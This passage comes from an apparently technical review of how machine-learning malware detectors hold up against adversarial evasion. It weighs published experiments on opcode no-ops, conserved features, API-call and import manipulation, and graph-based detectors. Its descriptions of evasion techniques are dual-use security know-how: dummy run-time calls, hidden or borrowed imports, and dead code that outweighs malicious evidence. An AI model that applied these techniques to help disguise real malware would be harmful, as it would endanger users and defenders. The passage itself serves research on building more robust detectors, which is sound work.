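They then altered the malware with existing obfuscation tools. When a tool added one to five plain no-ops to every method (a function in an Android app), the detector still missed only 5%. It missed 15% when the tools added branches that never run, 20% when they added methods with no useful function, and 25% when the added methods shared names with existing ones and contained arithmetic. Changing the control flow raised the figure to 27%, and encrypting the code raised it to 80%.

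The no-op result is surprising, since a no-op inserted between two opcodes breaks up the pair. *AsmRAG* (2026) argues that a model trained on instruction sequences will probably treat a program as unfamiliar after a no-op is added and a register is changed. That did not happen here, at least with no-ops alone. Perhaps there were too few of them to break up most of the pairs in the longer methods. The added methods and branches contributed ordinary-looking opcodes, and probably more of them than the no-ops did.

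The ranking of the techniques is plausible, but the exact percentages are doubtful. The false positive rate was 83% in the encryption test and between 16% and 35% in the others. Khalid and Hussain describe altering only the malware, so this rate should have stayed the same if every test used the same detector and harmless apps. They do not explain the variation.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Inserting no-ops still works against some image-based detectors. *Q-MALDetect* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded 32.9% of the time when guided by the parts of the image that most influenced an undefended detector. An attempt counted as a success only if the program file could be rebuilt and the detector then scored it as harmless. The detector also wrongly flagged 5.2% of harmless files, which is far too many for most uses.

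Newer models often use instruction embeddings, lists of numbers that represent instructions and are learned from the surrounding code. The most direct recent test of such models used a related task, deciding whether two pieces of machine code do the same thing. In *Fool Me If You Can*, Uhm, Kim and colleagues (2026) made 9,565 altered versions of 620 ordinary programs and tested six models on them. In one experiment, they added about 7 to 25 instructions of semantic no-ops at the start of functions.

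Adding no-ops caused three models that relied on instruction-level features to miss many more matching pairs. A fourth model, Trex, declined moderately. Two models that used control-flow graphs held up because the no-ops changed only the first block of each graph, but adding code that the program jumped over did affect them because it added a block.

Substituting instructions, reordering them and swapping registers can also disturb an embedding. When Uhm and colleagues made these changes, the share of matching pairs that the model BinShot found fell from 95% to 27%. The share for Trex, which learns from short traces of execution as well as from code, fell only from 91% to 83%. Both are language models adapted to machine code, so the type of network does not explain the difference. BinShot was relatively robust to another tool that rewrote arithmetic and control flow during compilation, so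 a model that fails against one alteration may withstand another.

Some instruction models have coped well with obfuscated code. Li and colleagues trained one to tell real instructions from data that a disassembler had mistaken for instructions. It recognised 99% of real instructions in normal programs and 92% in the routines that unpack programs, which are often heavily obfuscated. An older embedding model, PalmTree, dropped from 94% to 64%. Using the new model's output, a simple classifier detected packing in 95% of the packed malware that the two signature tools had almost entirely missed, and wrongly flagged 0.3% of unpacked programs. That is a strong result for detecting packing, but many harmless programs are packed too.

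The best recent result for detecting malware itself comes from a system that does not rely on opcodes alone. *Hardware-Assisted Multi-Stage Ransomware Detection with Adaptive Machine Learning* (2026) reports 88.3% accuracy on ransomware altered by five methods, including added no-ops and substituted opcodes, which was 4.1% below its accuracy on unaltered samples. A competing detector fell below 50% when the researchers substituted opcodes or packed the programs. The researchers attribute their system's advantage to adversarial training of its static part and to detailed hardware traces of the running program, so the result does not show how well its opcode features would resist these changes without either.

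## What makes a feature hard to evade

Dummy instructions can change a malware program's opcode frequencies without breaking it, because the program doesn't depend on those frequencies. Ransomware works equally well whether "push" makes up 20% or 18% of its opcodes. A detector should be harder to evade if it relies on properties the malware needs in order to work.

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines a feature as conserved if changing it alone would break the malicious function. The definition covers only features with two values, such as whether a document contains a script. If a malicious document does its harm through a script, removing the script makes the document harmless, so the presence of a script is a conserved feature. The presence of an author's name is not, because the attack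 works without one.

A feature may be conserved against one kind of alteration but not another. If someone deletes a function that ransomware uses from its import list and changes nothing else, the program stops working. But if an attacker also rewrites the program to look up that function while running, it no longer needs the entry.

### Three properties of a resistant feature

A feature resists evasion only if the malware can't work without it, added content can't outweigh it, and the detector can still detect it.

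Ransomware can't encrypt a user's documents without writing to files. But word processors write files too, so a detector has to weigh this feature against the rest of the program. An attacker can leave the file-writing function in the import list and add code and text typical of office software until these outweigh it and the detector classifies the program as harmless. Alternatively, the attacker can pack the program, so that a static detector analyses mainly the unpacking routine and doesn't find the file-writing function.

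Spam filters have also had the first of these problems. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, recall that more than twenty years ago Lowd and Meek showed how spammers could get a message past a filter by adding a few "good words" common in legitimate e-mail, without removing the advertisement.

A detector can also miss a feature without any effort by the attacker. Many Android detectors check for a fixed list of strings, such as permissions, API calls and web addresses, which their designers choose during training. These detectors cannot use anything missing from the list as evidence, even if the malware needs it. Herzog and colleagues used a list of 10,000 strings and found that it covered a median of 27% of an app's strings in the later test period. Of the distinct strings in that period, 85% had never occurred in the training year.

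Whether malware needs a feature depends on the malware and on the changes the attacker can make. The model determines whether added content can outweigh the feature, and the extraction method determines whether the detector can detect it at all. A feature that resists evasion in one detector can therefore be useless in another.

### Changing the numbers and changing the program

A feature-space attack changes only the feature vector, the list of numbers that the model receives. A problem-space attack modifies the program itself and has to keep it working, which rules out many changes. For example, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out that replacing a call that writes a file with one that reads it changes what the program does.

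Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints on a real attack:

- The attacker can use only the available transformations. Some attackers can add code but not safely remove any.
- The program must keep its behaviour. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so in practice this means passing a chosen set of tests.
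- The result must be plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The alteration must survive preprocessing, such as a scanner's removal of dead code before it extracts features.

An extended version by Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) replaces the preprocessing constraint with "absent artifacts", which emphasizes leaving no telltale traces. Plain no-ops would preserve an Android app's behaviour, but they would look odd and a scanner could easily remove them.

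Even an allowed change rarely affects only the intended feature. Suppose an attacker wants to add an API call that is common in harmless programs. The call needs valid parameters and perhaps other code that it depends on, and these bring features of their own. Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features. If x is the original feature vector, δ the intended change and η the side effects, the altered program has the vector

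x + δ + η

The attacker usually can't calculate η exactly in advance, and η may move the score in either direction. Adding code from a harmless app can even make malware look more suspicious, because that code may contain features that are common in malware.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a real attack can exist only if some allowed change to the feature vector would evade the detector. A defender who shows that no allowed change does so has ruled out real attacks too, as long as the rules for allowed changes permit everything an attacker could do. An evasive vector doesn't guarantee a real attack, because there may be no working program that has that vector. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes an Android benchmark that therefore tests detectors against altered vectors and altered apps in separate tracks.

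### Conserved features in four PDF detectors

Tong and colleagues tested the value of conserved features on four detectors of malicious PDF files. A PDF contains objects, such as pages and scripts, that refer to one another and can be arranged as a tree. Two of the detectors, SL2013 and its successor Hidost, record which paths through this tree a file contains, such as a path to a script that runs when someone opens the file. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses properties such as the file's size and how many times certain keywords occur. PDFRate-R uses the values themselves, while PDFRate-B records only whether each value is zero.

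To find conserved features, the researchers deleted the objects in a malicious PDF one at a time and ran the file in a sandbox after each deletion. If the malicious behaviour remained, the file had not needed that object. They then replaced each of the remaining objects with one from a harmless file and checked again. Different files needed different objects, so the researchers counted a feature as conserved only if more than a quarter of the malicious files that had it needed it. Some malicious files may therefore work without a conserved feature.

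The researchers found 8 conserved features for SL2013, 7 for Hidost and 4 for PDFRate-B. About half concerned JavaScript. Another was whether the file had pages, which harmless PDFs also have, so a feature that malware needs may not help a detector recognise it. They had no definition of a conserved feature for PDFRate-R's numerical values.

When a standard statistical method selected 8 of SL2013's features, only 3 were conserved, and it had to select 510 to include all 8 conserved features. Such methods select the features that best separate the training files. These can include signs of an attacker's laziness, such as a missing author's name, which the attacker could easily correct.

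The main attack, EvadeML, added, deleted and swapped objects in real PDFs. It had access to the detector's scores and used a sandbox to check that the files were still malicious. Tong and colleagues ran it on 100 malicious PDFs against each original detector and against adversarially trained versions. In each round of this training, they attacked the detector, added the successful evasions to the training data and retrained it. They compared training on real files altered by EvadeML with training on altered feature vectors, and tried the vectors both with and without a rule that conserved features must stay unchanged.

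The table shows the share of the 100 PDFs for which EvadeML failed.

| Detector | Features | Conserved | No retraining | Retrained on altered vectors | Retrained on altered vectors, conserved features fixed | Retrained on altered files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087, yes/no | 8 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 961, yes/no | 7 | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate-R | 135, numerical | Not defined | 2% | 100% | Not applicable | 96% |
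| PDFRate-B | 135, yes/no | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

Keeping a few conserved features fixed during training made a large difference for the two detectors based on file structure. When those features could change, the simulated attacker could "evade" detection by removing the malicious script, and the detector learned to flag feature vectors that no working malware would have. This is probably why training without fixed features made the detectors miss more unaltered malware at low false positive rates. Fixing the features recovered much of that loss.

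To the researchers' surprise, PDFRate-B resisted every attack without retraining, while the version that used amounts resisted only 2% of them. One possible reason is that, as with opcode n-grams, adding content easily changes an amount but can't make something that is present look absent.

A version of SL2013 that used only its 8 conserved features resisted EvadeML on all 100 files. But it missed 11% of unaltered malware, even at a false positive rate of 4%. Flagging every PDF with JavaScript missed 14% at the same false positive rate.

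Tong and colleagues then tried attacks that the detectors had not met in training. MalGAN, which only adds features, reduced the resistance of the detectors hardened against EvadeML to 0% in most cases. The detectors trained with conserved features fixed resisted it completely. (MalGAN altered vectors and not actual files, but the researchers considered its additions easy to make in a real PDF.)

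Two other attacks hid the conserved features from the detector. One used files with malicious scripts on paths that SL2013 and Hidost did not record, and detectors using only conserved features missed a fair number of these files. The other wrote keywords in an alternative notation that the PDF standard allows but PDFRate's extractor did not recognise. A detector using only PDFRate-B's 4 conserved features caught none of these attacks. The version trained against simulated attacks that left those features unchanged still resisted 98% of them, so it must have learned to use other evidence as well. Conserved features were therefore more useful for limiting the simulated attacker than as the only evidence of malware.

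### Where the argument from necessity fails

It is tempting to conclude that a detector is robust because it uses something the malware needs. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. The malware can't do its harm without a certain feature, so every altered version that still works has it.
2. The extractor records this feature whenever a program has it.
3. The detector flags every program in which the extractor records this feature, whatever else the program contains.

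If all three are true, the detector flags every altered version that still works. This would make it robust in the sense defined by Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. Let φ(P) be the features of program P, f the model's score and τ the threshold. The detector is robust if, for every program P′ that the attacker can make from P,

f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ

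In other words, no available alteration can turn a malicious verdict into a harmless one.

Malware may not need a feature if a substitute exists. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of an attacker who replaces one Windows call for creating files with an equivalent one. The malware needs to create files but doesn't need that particular call, so a feature that counts both calls together would be unaffected. The extractor may also miss a feature that is present, as PDFRate's did when the keywords were in another notation.

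The third premise fails when a model also gives weight to signs that a program is harmless. Suppose a detector adds up a weight for each feature and flags any program that scores at least 1. A feature the malware needs contributes 3 points. If an attacker adds five features that each contribute −0.5, the total falls to 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and the program passes, even though the malware still has the needed feature and the extractor still records it. Herzog and colleagues show that simple neural networks using yes/no features also begin by summing the contributions of individual features, so added content can cancel malicious evidence in them.

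Pierazzi and colleagues demonstrated this with real Android apps. They attacked DREBIN, a detector that adds up weights for permissions, web addresses and other parts of an app. They added code from harmless apps to malware, behind conditions that are never true, and removed nothing, so the evidence that had led DREBIN to flag the malware was still present. Every altered app their tool managed to produce evaded DREBIN. The same was true of a hardened version that spread its weights more evenly, so that an attacker had to add more features.

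The attackers in this test knew everything about the detector, so their perfect success rate is weak evidence of how an outsider would fare. The researchers checked only that the altered apps installed and started, and assumed the apps otherwise still worked because the added code never ran. Still, the test is strong evidence against the premise, because the attack succeeded without hiding or removing any malicious feature. PDF malware detectors have the same weakness. According to Herzog and colleagues, Šrndić and Laskov inserted content into malicious PDFs and lowered PDFRate's scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%.

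A designer could make the premise true by flagging every program that has the needed feature, but the JavaScript test shows that this can cause many false alarms. Some models instead ignore signs that a program is harmless, which usually makes them somewhat less accurate.

### From PDF files to programs

Some of these results may not carry over from PDF files to executables. A PDF reader runs a script only if the file presents it in a form the reader recognises, which leaves the attacker few alternatives. The author of a Windows program can choose among many instruction sequences that do the same job. Finding conserved features by deletion would probably also work less well on executables, because deleting almost any part of a program's working code may crash it. The test could therefore mark a feature as needed even when an attacker could easily replace it with something equivalent.

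Many program features, including opcode frequencies, are also numerical. Tong and colleagues left defining conserved features for numerical values to future work and suspected that it might be inherently harder.

Training on altered feature vectors helped the PDF detectors considerably but did almost nothing for a Windows detector in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022). The original detector recognised 76.3% of malware files altered by a real attack. Retraining on freely altered vectors gave 76.8%, and retraining on vectors that obeyed known rules of the file format gave 75.8%. Retraining on 1,500 real altered files gave 95.2%. Using four times as many altered vectors did not help, because they differed from the originals much less than the real altered files did, and in different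 ways.

This experiment took its rules mainly from the Windows file format, not from what each piece of malware needed, so it did not test conserved features directly. It does show that a few correct constraints are not always enough to make altered vectors resemble real attacks. The outcome also varies by field. In the same study, unrealistic vectors fully protected detectors of botnet traffic, the network traffic of hijacked computers.

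Gimenez and colleagues give more encouraging evidence that the choice of features matters for Windows programs. They write that an attacker can change almost any static feature at least partly by adding useless content. Proportions are especially fragile because added content dilutes them. Gimenez and colleagues therefore chose 40 features that are hard to change in the attacker's favour without the malware's source code. Several are counts, such as the number of imported functions, which an attacker can easily raise but not easily lower.

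They compared these 40 features with the much larger EMBER set by running eight automatic attacks on 200 malware samples. A random forest resisted all eight attacks for 81.0% of the samples with the EMBER features and 98.5% with the 40 features. However, the chance that the detector would score a random malicious file above a random harmless one fell slightly, from 96.2% to 94.6%. Resistance rose even more for a classifier that compares each file with its nearest neighbours, from 0% to 93.5%.

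Each attack had only 60 seconds per sample, so an attacker with more time might do better. The choice of features also assumes that the attacker lacks the source code. That may be true of criminals who rent malware, but the people who write it can change the code directly.

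## API calls as features: the case for them and the evidence

A program uses API calls to request operations from the operating system, such as reading a file or contacting a server. Ransomware can encrypt documents with many different instruction sequences, but every version has to use Windows to open the files and write to them. Plain no-ops make no API calls, so adding them leaves a program's calls unchanged. This is the case for expecting API features to resist evasion better than opcodes do.

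Researchers use the term "API features" for three different things, however, and the argument doesn't work equally well for all of them.

### Three features with one name

The import list in a Windows program file names the outside functions the program expects to use. A detector can extract it quickly, without running or disassembling the program. But the list can include functions that the program never calls, and it omits functions that the program looks up while running.

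A detector can also recover calls from the code itself, which shows where in the program each call occurs. This works well for Android apps because their code usually keeps the names of system functions. However, the recovered calls include any in dead code, and reflection can hide the target of a call. The order of the recovered calls is also unreliable, which is why Chen and colleagues did so poorly with call sequences from disassembled Windows malware.

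The third feature is the sequence of API calls that a sandbox records while the program runs. It includes calls to functions missing from the import list and leaves out calls in dead code. An attacker can still lengthen the sequence with dummy calls or reorder calls that don't depend on one another.

The effect of a dummy call depends on how the detector represents the sequence. Suppose ransomware opens a file, reads it, writes to it and closes it, and an attacker adds a request for the current time between the read and the write. If the features record which calls occur, all four original calls are still present. If they record frequencies, the share of each original call falls from 1/4 to 1/5. If they record pairs of consecutive calls, the pair "read, write" disappears. Dummy instructions affect opcode features in the same way, but to change these API features, the added item has to be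 a call.

### One malware program against three classifiers

Kucuk and Yan trained three random forests to sort Windows programs into 12 malware families and one class of harmless programs. The first forest used the frequencies of single opcodes, the second used the presence or absence of each imported function, and the third used the frequencies of 463 system calls made at run time. Programs use system calls, usually through API functions, to make requests to the core of the operating system. On unaltered programs, the average F-measure was 0.893 for opcodes, 0.878 for imports and 0.924 for system calls.

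The researchers then took the source code of Rbot, a malware program that lets its owner control an infected computer remotely, and tried to make each classifier assign the program to each of the 12 other classes. This is called targeted misclassification. Only the attempts to have Rbot classified as harmless were evasion in the usual sense. The simulated attacker knew what type of feature the classifier used and could see its answers, but not its internal workings.

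| Classifier | Alteration | Targets reached | Targets missed | Effect on file size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opcodes | Added code that never runs | 9 of 12 (75%) | Bagle, Ldpinch, Lmir | About 14 times as large on average |
| Imports | Hid imports by looking functions up at run time | 10 of 12 (83.3%) | Bagle, Vundo | 2.9% larger on average |
| System calls | Added dummy API calls that run | 11 of 12 (91.7%) | Vundo | Almost none |

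To check that the altered programs still worked, Kucuk and Yan sent them six commands from a control server and compared the responses with the expected ones.

The percentages differ by only one target at each step, so they are weak evidence that API features are easier to evade than opcodes. The opcode and system-call classifiers account for four failures in 24 attempts. If those failures had fallen at random, a split at least as uneven as three to one would occur about 59% of the time. The evidence is weaker still because all the attempts used the same malware and so were not independent. Each classifier also faced a different alteration, so the gap could reflect the alterations and not the features. All three classifiers failed on the harmless class, the target that matters most for detection.

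The versions of Rbot that fooled the opcode classifier needed a lot of added code, and the largest was 77 times the size of the original. Yet the sandbox recorded 72 distinct API calls for each of them, the same number as for the original. This supports the argument for run-time calls, since the dead code changed the opcode frequencies but not the number of distinct calls. However, dummy calls fooled the system-call classifier with hardly any increase in file size.

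The import test also shows that malware authors were already hiding imports. Rbot's own code hid 110 functions, and Kucuk and Yan had to undo this to get a suitable starting point. The program then imported 213 functions, of which their method could hide 163.

### When the import list describes another program

An attacker can also add misleading imports. *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest run by Microsoft and the security company CUJO AI, in which teams built detectors and attacked one another's. The researchers' own entry was a random forest whose features included the names of imported libraries and functions. It weighted the names by TF-IDF, a method from text search that gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one document but rare in others. The detector caught all 50 of the contest's original malware samples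 at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Ceschin's team then attacked their own detector. They put each malware sample inside a wrapper program that released it at run time, but this didn't reliably evade the detector. When they packed the wrapper to reduce its visible imports, the detector's confidence that it was malware increased. They think most classifiers learn to treat packing itself as a sign of malware.

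Adding imports worked much better. The researchers gave the wrapper the same imports as the Windows Calculator by placing calls to them in a function that never ran. All 50 altered samples then evaded the detector.

This is strong evidence that an import list can misrepresent what a program does, but weaker evidence that added imports can outweigh malicious ones, because the wrapper had already hidden the malware's own import list. The attackers had also built the detector, so they knew it unusually well.

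Retraining didn't solve the problem. When Ceschin and colleagues added 594 altered samples from the previous year's contest to the training data, the detector caught all of their new altered samples, but it also flagged 78.54% of harmless Windows applications. A detector that depends heavily on imports can hardly flag malware without also flagging a calculator that has the same imports.

*Learning to Look Benign* (2026) reports that added imports can still mislead static classifiers toward a class the attacker chooses. Its test covered one dataset with six classes of Windows programs, and it notes that monitoring the altered programs as they run might catch them.

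### Calls in code that never runs

For calls recovered from code, *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known test of dummy calls, which was on Android. The researchers took one malicious app that 39 of 67 scanners on VirusTotal flagged and added several function calls common in harmless apps, behind a condition that is never true. The number of scanners flagging the app fell to 33, and it also evaded the machine-learning detector DREBIN.

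A drop of six scanners for one app is only suggestive. The main experiment was much larger, but it tested API calls less directly. Sun and colleagues estimated how strongly each feature pushed a model's verdict towards "malicious" or "harmless", then added the 75 features that seemed most useful for evasion. Only 17 of these were API calls. The others included 23 network addresses and 19 permission-related features.

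With all 75 changes, the share of malware detected by one model, of which the attacker had full knowledge, fell from 96.87% to 14.36%. The average number of VirusTotal scanners flagging an app fell from 33.69 to 23.31 out of 60. Sun and colleagues describe this as bypassing an average of 36.69 scanners, but 26.31 of those had already missed the original apps, so the changes account for only about ten.

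Another set of 75 features, chosen by simple counts, contained only one API call and still reduced the average to 27.35 scanners. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the drop came from API calls, but it does show that detectors can give weight to code that never runs, as Pierazzi and colleagues had also found with DREBIN. A run-time recording would not have included any of these unreachable calls.

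### Dummy calls that do run

To fool a detector that uses run-time recordings, an attacker must add API calls that the program actually executes. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack*, tested how much protection this gives. They ran 500,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious, for two minutes each in a sandbox that recorded 314 types of API call. After removing unsuitable samples, including malware that tried to detect the sandbox, they trained 14 kinds of classifier. Each classifier divided a recording into segments of 140 calls and flagged the program if it classified any segment as malicious. False positive rates were between 0.5% and 1%.

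The simulated attacker knew which calls the sandbox recorded but could see only the classifier's verdicts. It therefore used a transfer attack, choosing the dummy calls using a substitute model. The attack never removed or replaced the malware's own calls.

The attack, which added API calls to malware, evaded detection for between 69.7% and 100% of the samples that the classifiers had first detected. Against one neural network, adding chosen calls worked 95.7% of the time, while adding random calls worked only about half the time. All 18,000 altered samples still made their original calls in the original order, with the same return values. The researchers also examined the ransomware WannaCry by hand. A classifier that had detected the original missed the altered version, which still encrypted files.

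A second paper removed the need for a substitute model. Rosenberg, Elovici and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers*, used the same collection of programs but far fewer requests to the target: about 143 per sample instead of 2,258 for one neural network. This attack succeeded about 98% of the time when the attacker could see scores and 88% when it could see only verdicts. The table compares the two attacks when only verdicts were visible. (An LSTM is a neural network that processes a sequence in order and retains information from earlier items.)

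| Classifier | Success of the 2017 attack | Success of the 2018 attack | Calls added in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99.99% | 87.96% | 22.22% |
| Two-directional LSTM | 93.48% | 76.04% | 22.18% |
| Random forest | 99.44% | 89.42% | 5.20% |
| Support vector machine | 70.90% | 60.22% | 3.82% |
| Logistic regression | 69.73% | 58.64% | 4.43% |
| Boosted trees | 71.45% | 58.84% | 13.99% |

The three classifiers that resisted best were also the least accurate on unaltered programs, so the most accurate model was one of the easier ones to evade. In 2017 the researchers attributed the three classifiers' resistance to differences from the substitute model. That can't be the whole reason, because the same three resisted best in 2018, when there was no substitute. In 2018 the researchers' explanation was that simple linear models give many individual calls little weight. This fits two of the three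 but not the boosted trees, which are not linear.

The two papers also give different average lengths for the recordings, about 100,000 calls in one and 10,000 in the other. For the LSTM, their percentages of calls added by the older attack differ by the same factor of ten, so both work out to only about two added calls per program. The newer attack needed many more. The 2018 paper points out that added calls delay the malware's real work, and that too many can make the program look abnormal in other ways.

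These results seriously weaken the argument that no-ops can't affect API features, because an API call can be a no-op if it succeeds without changing anything important. Of the 314 types of call in the 2018 study, the researchers excluded only two as impossible to use this way, one that shuts down Windows and one that ends a process.

Adding a different type of feature made evasion harder, but the advantage was much smaller when the attacker could alter that feature too. In a smaller test, Rosenberg and colleagues trained a classifier on both API calls and the text strings in the file. Dummy calls alone fooled it 45.95% of the time, compared with 96.03% for a classifier that used only calls. When the attacker also altered the strings, the success rate rose to 82.27%. Kucuk and Yan had also suggested that combining features would make attacks harder.

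Malware may not make the same API calls every time it runs, so dummy calls chosen to fit one recording may not fit the next. *Tarallo* was designed to handle this variation. It reports high evasion rates in preliminary tests on two recurrent neural networks (the family that includes LSTMs), with the malware still working. It also notes that an earlier attack on call sequences had to add a very large number of calls against newer classifiers. Those classifiers made the earlier attack harder, but *Tarallo*'s results indicate that detectors using call sequences can still be evaded.

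### Arguments and return values

A detector could try to tell useful API calls from dummy ones by their arguments and return values. A call usually has arguments, such as the name of the file to open, and returns a value that may show whether it succeeded. A call that always fails, or that repeatedly does something pointless, might stand out.

Checking return values can help a detector spot dummy calls only if those calls fail. Rosenberg and colleagues expected some detectors to ignore failed calls, so they used dummy calls that succeed. Harmless programs also make calls that fail. For example, a program running for the first time may look for settings that do not exist yet.

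Arguments add information to API calls, and the 2017 attack included a version for detectors that use them. This version treated each combination of a call and its main arguments as a separate type of call. The researchers concluded that arguments were no obstacle, but they gave no separate success rate, so it is unclear how much harder arguments made the attack. At the level of detail they used, 220 million recorded calls contained only several hundred distinct combinations. Arguments at that level would give a detector little extra information for separating real calls from dummy ones.

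More recent work shows that API call arguments can improve classification, depending on how the designer encodes them. *Demystifying Feature Engineering in Malware Analysis of API Call Sequences* (Qu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares two approaches to sorting about 44,000 harmless programs and a similar number of malicious ones into a harmless class and six types of malware. The first uses a separate, hand-designed encoding for each kind of data, such as function names, text and memory addresses. The second treats the whole recording as ordinary text. The best model reached an F-measure of 99.1% with the first approach and 89.7% with the second.

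Function names contributed most in both cases. Arguments helped when the encoding was hand-designed, although text arguments added very little to names alone. When the model treated everything as text, adding any kind of argument made the results worse.

Qu and colleagues also found that the models often relied on memory addresses and handles, which are temporary labels that Windows gives to open files and other resources. Both can change each time the same program runs, so they are poor evidence of what the program does. Using more details of each call therefore doesn't necessarily improve a detector's features.

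The study didn't test any of these models on altered malware, so its results don't show whether call arguments make evasion harder. It also didn't test return values, though it mentions an earlier detector that used them. Filtering out dummy calls by their details remains a reasonable idea, but neither Rosenberg's nor Qu's results show how well it works.

### Ransomware detectors under reordering

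An attacker can also keep the same calls but change their order. Some calls must stay in sequence, since a program must open a file before reading it, but independent calls can be swapped without affecting how the program works.

*Hardware-Assisted Multi-Stage Ransomware Detection with Adaptive Machine Learning* tested detectors on programs altered in five ways, one of which was reordering independent API calls. Reordering lowered the accuracy of Rwarmor, a competing detector that uses both static and run-time information, from an average of 76.1% on unaltered programs to around 59%. The researchers' own system stayed between 86% and 90% under all five alterations.

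But Rwarmor wasn't doing very well even before the reordering. The published test set contained 385 ransomware samples and 133 harmless programs, so a detector that flagged everything would have been right 74% of the time. The drop still suggests that Rwarmor depended on order, but it is weaker evidence of how much a good sequence detector would lose.

The new system's success also doesn't show that API sequences can withstand reordering. Only its static part uses API calls, and its adversarial training and hardware traces could explain this result as well as its resistance to added no-ops. The researchers also tested every detector with general alterations and did not search for the ones most likely to defeat each. Rosenberg's comparison of random and chosen calls shows how much difference such a search can make.

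Pan, Shu and Alemayoh (2025), in *Towards Low-Latency and Adaptive Ransomware Detection Using Contrastive Learning*, tested a related design on six ransomware families. They added redundant instructions, delayed the encryption, or mixed harmless-looking blocks of code with malicious ones. Three competing detectors became noticeably less accurate, while theirs remained stable over 20 trials.

The detector compares recordings by dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses sequences to find the best match. If one recording contains the events A, B, C and another contains A, a long pause, B, C, the method can still match all three events. It can't match all three if the second recording has the order B, A, C, because the alignment can only move forward. The method probably explains the detector's resistance to delays and inserted blocks, but it gives less reason to expect resistance to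 true reordering. Pan and colleagues used hardware traces instead of API calls, so their results support the matching method more than they support API features.

### Which changes API features resist

The three API features fail in different ways. The table shows how alterations affect each one, assuming the detector can extract the feature correctly.

| Alteration | Import list | Calls recovered from code | Calls recorded at run time |
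|---|---|---|---|
| No-ops that make no call | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Calls in dead code | Can gain entries | Gains calls | Unchanged |
| Dummy calls that run | Can gain entries | Gains calls | Gains calls |
| Looking up a function at run time | Loses the entry | Can lose the name | Still includes the call |
| Reordering independent calls | Unchanged | Order can change | Order changes |
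| Replacing a call with an equivalent one | Can change | Changes | Can change |

Detectors that use API calls are therefore harder to evade than those that use opcodes if the attacker only adds or rewrites instructions that make no calls. The experiments do not show this advantage if the attacker targets the calls themselves. Import lists look particularly weak, because an attacker can add and remove entries without changing what the program does.

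The one real advantage of run-time calls is that they are difficult to remove. Rosenberg and colleagues added calls rather than removing them because safe removal would have meant analysing each malware program by hand. Kucuk and Yan also left the original calls in place when they attacked the system-call classifier. In both experiments the recordings still contained evidence of malicious behaviour, but the added calls outweighed it, as added code had done with DREBIN.

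## Program graphs as features: the case for them and the evidence

A backup tool and a piece of ransomware may make many of the same API calls, since both read documents, encrypt them and write the results to disk. A graph of the program also shows how its parts connect. Many researchers expect these connections to be harder to disguise than the number or order of a program's calls.

### Three kinds of graph

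Detectors usually use static analysis to obtain control-flow graphs, which connect blocks of instructions, and function call graphs, which connect whole functions.

A system-call dependence graph is built from a recording of a running program. Its nodes are the system calls the program made, and an edge joins two calls if the later one uses the earlier one's output. For example, when ransomware opens a document, Windows returns a handle, and the program passes that handle to the call that reads the document. The graph then has an edge from "open" to "read". If the program also gets the system time but never uses it, that call has no edges.

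Each type of graph captures a different aspect of a program's behaviour, according to the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026). The graphs also differ greatly in size. A detailed graph of a real application can have millions of nodes, too many for a neural network to process (Tran, Dahle and colleagues, *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring*, 2026). Function call graphs are much smaller, and *A Survey on Malware Detection with Graph Representation Learning* (2023) calls them a predominant choice for graph-based detection. A function call graph alone does not show what happens inside each function, so designers often attach further information to the nodes.

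### How a graph neural network produces a score

A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers for each node, such as how many arithmetic instructions a block contains. Over several rounds, it combines each node's numbers with those of its neighbours. It then pools the numbers of all the nodes into one list for the whole program, often by averaging them. Its last layers turn that list into a score between 0 and 1.

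Suppose each function has one number, 1 if it encrypts data and 0 if it does not. In each round, a function's new number is the average of its own number and that of the one function it calls. A function that walks through folders starts at 0 but calls the encryption function, so it moves to 0.5 after one round. The function that calls the folder-walker is still at 0 after that round and moves to 0.25 in the next, so its number now reflects encryption two calls away. Real networks give each function a much longer list of numbers and learn during training how to combine the lists.

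MalGraph, a detector for Windows programs, uses graphs at two levels. It first turns each function's control-flow graph into a list of numbers, then uses that list as the starting values for the function's node in the function call graph.

### Testing the case for graphs

The main argument for graphs is that a no-op placed in a straight run of instructions lengthens one block but adds no node or edge. Renaming variables or swapping registers doesn't change the structure either. The structure also reflects what the program does. For example, ransomware needs code that finds files, code that encrypts them, and some path between the two.

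Malware does not need one particular graph, because a programmer can split one function into several, or merge several into one, without changing the program's behaviour. No-ops can also change the numbers attached to a node, even if they leave the edges unchanged.

*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a good test of the argument, with attacks on MalGraph, on Magic, a second graph detector that uses only control-flow graphs, and on MalConv, a neural network that processes raw bytes. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, MalGraph caught 92.8% of unaltered malware, Magic 89.3% and MalConv 86.5%, so the graph detectors were at least as good as MalConv before the attacks.

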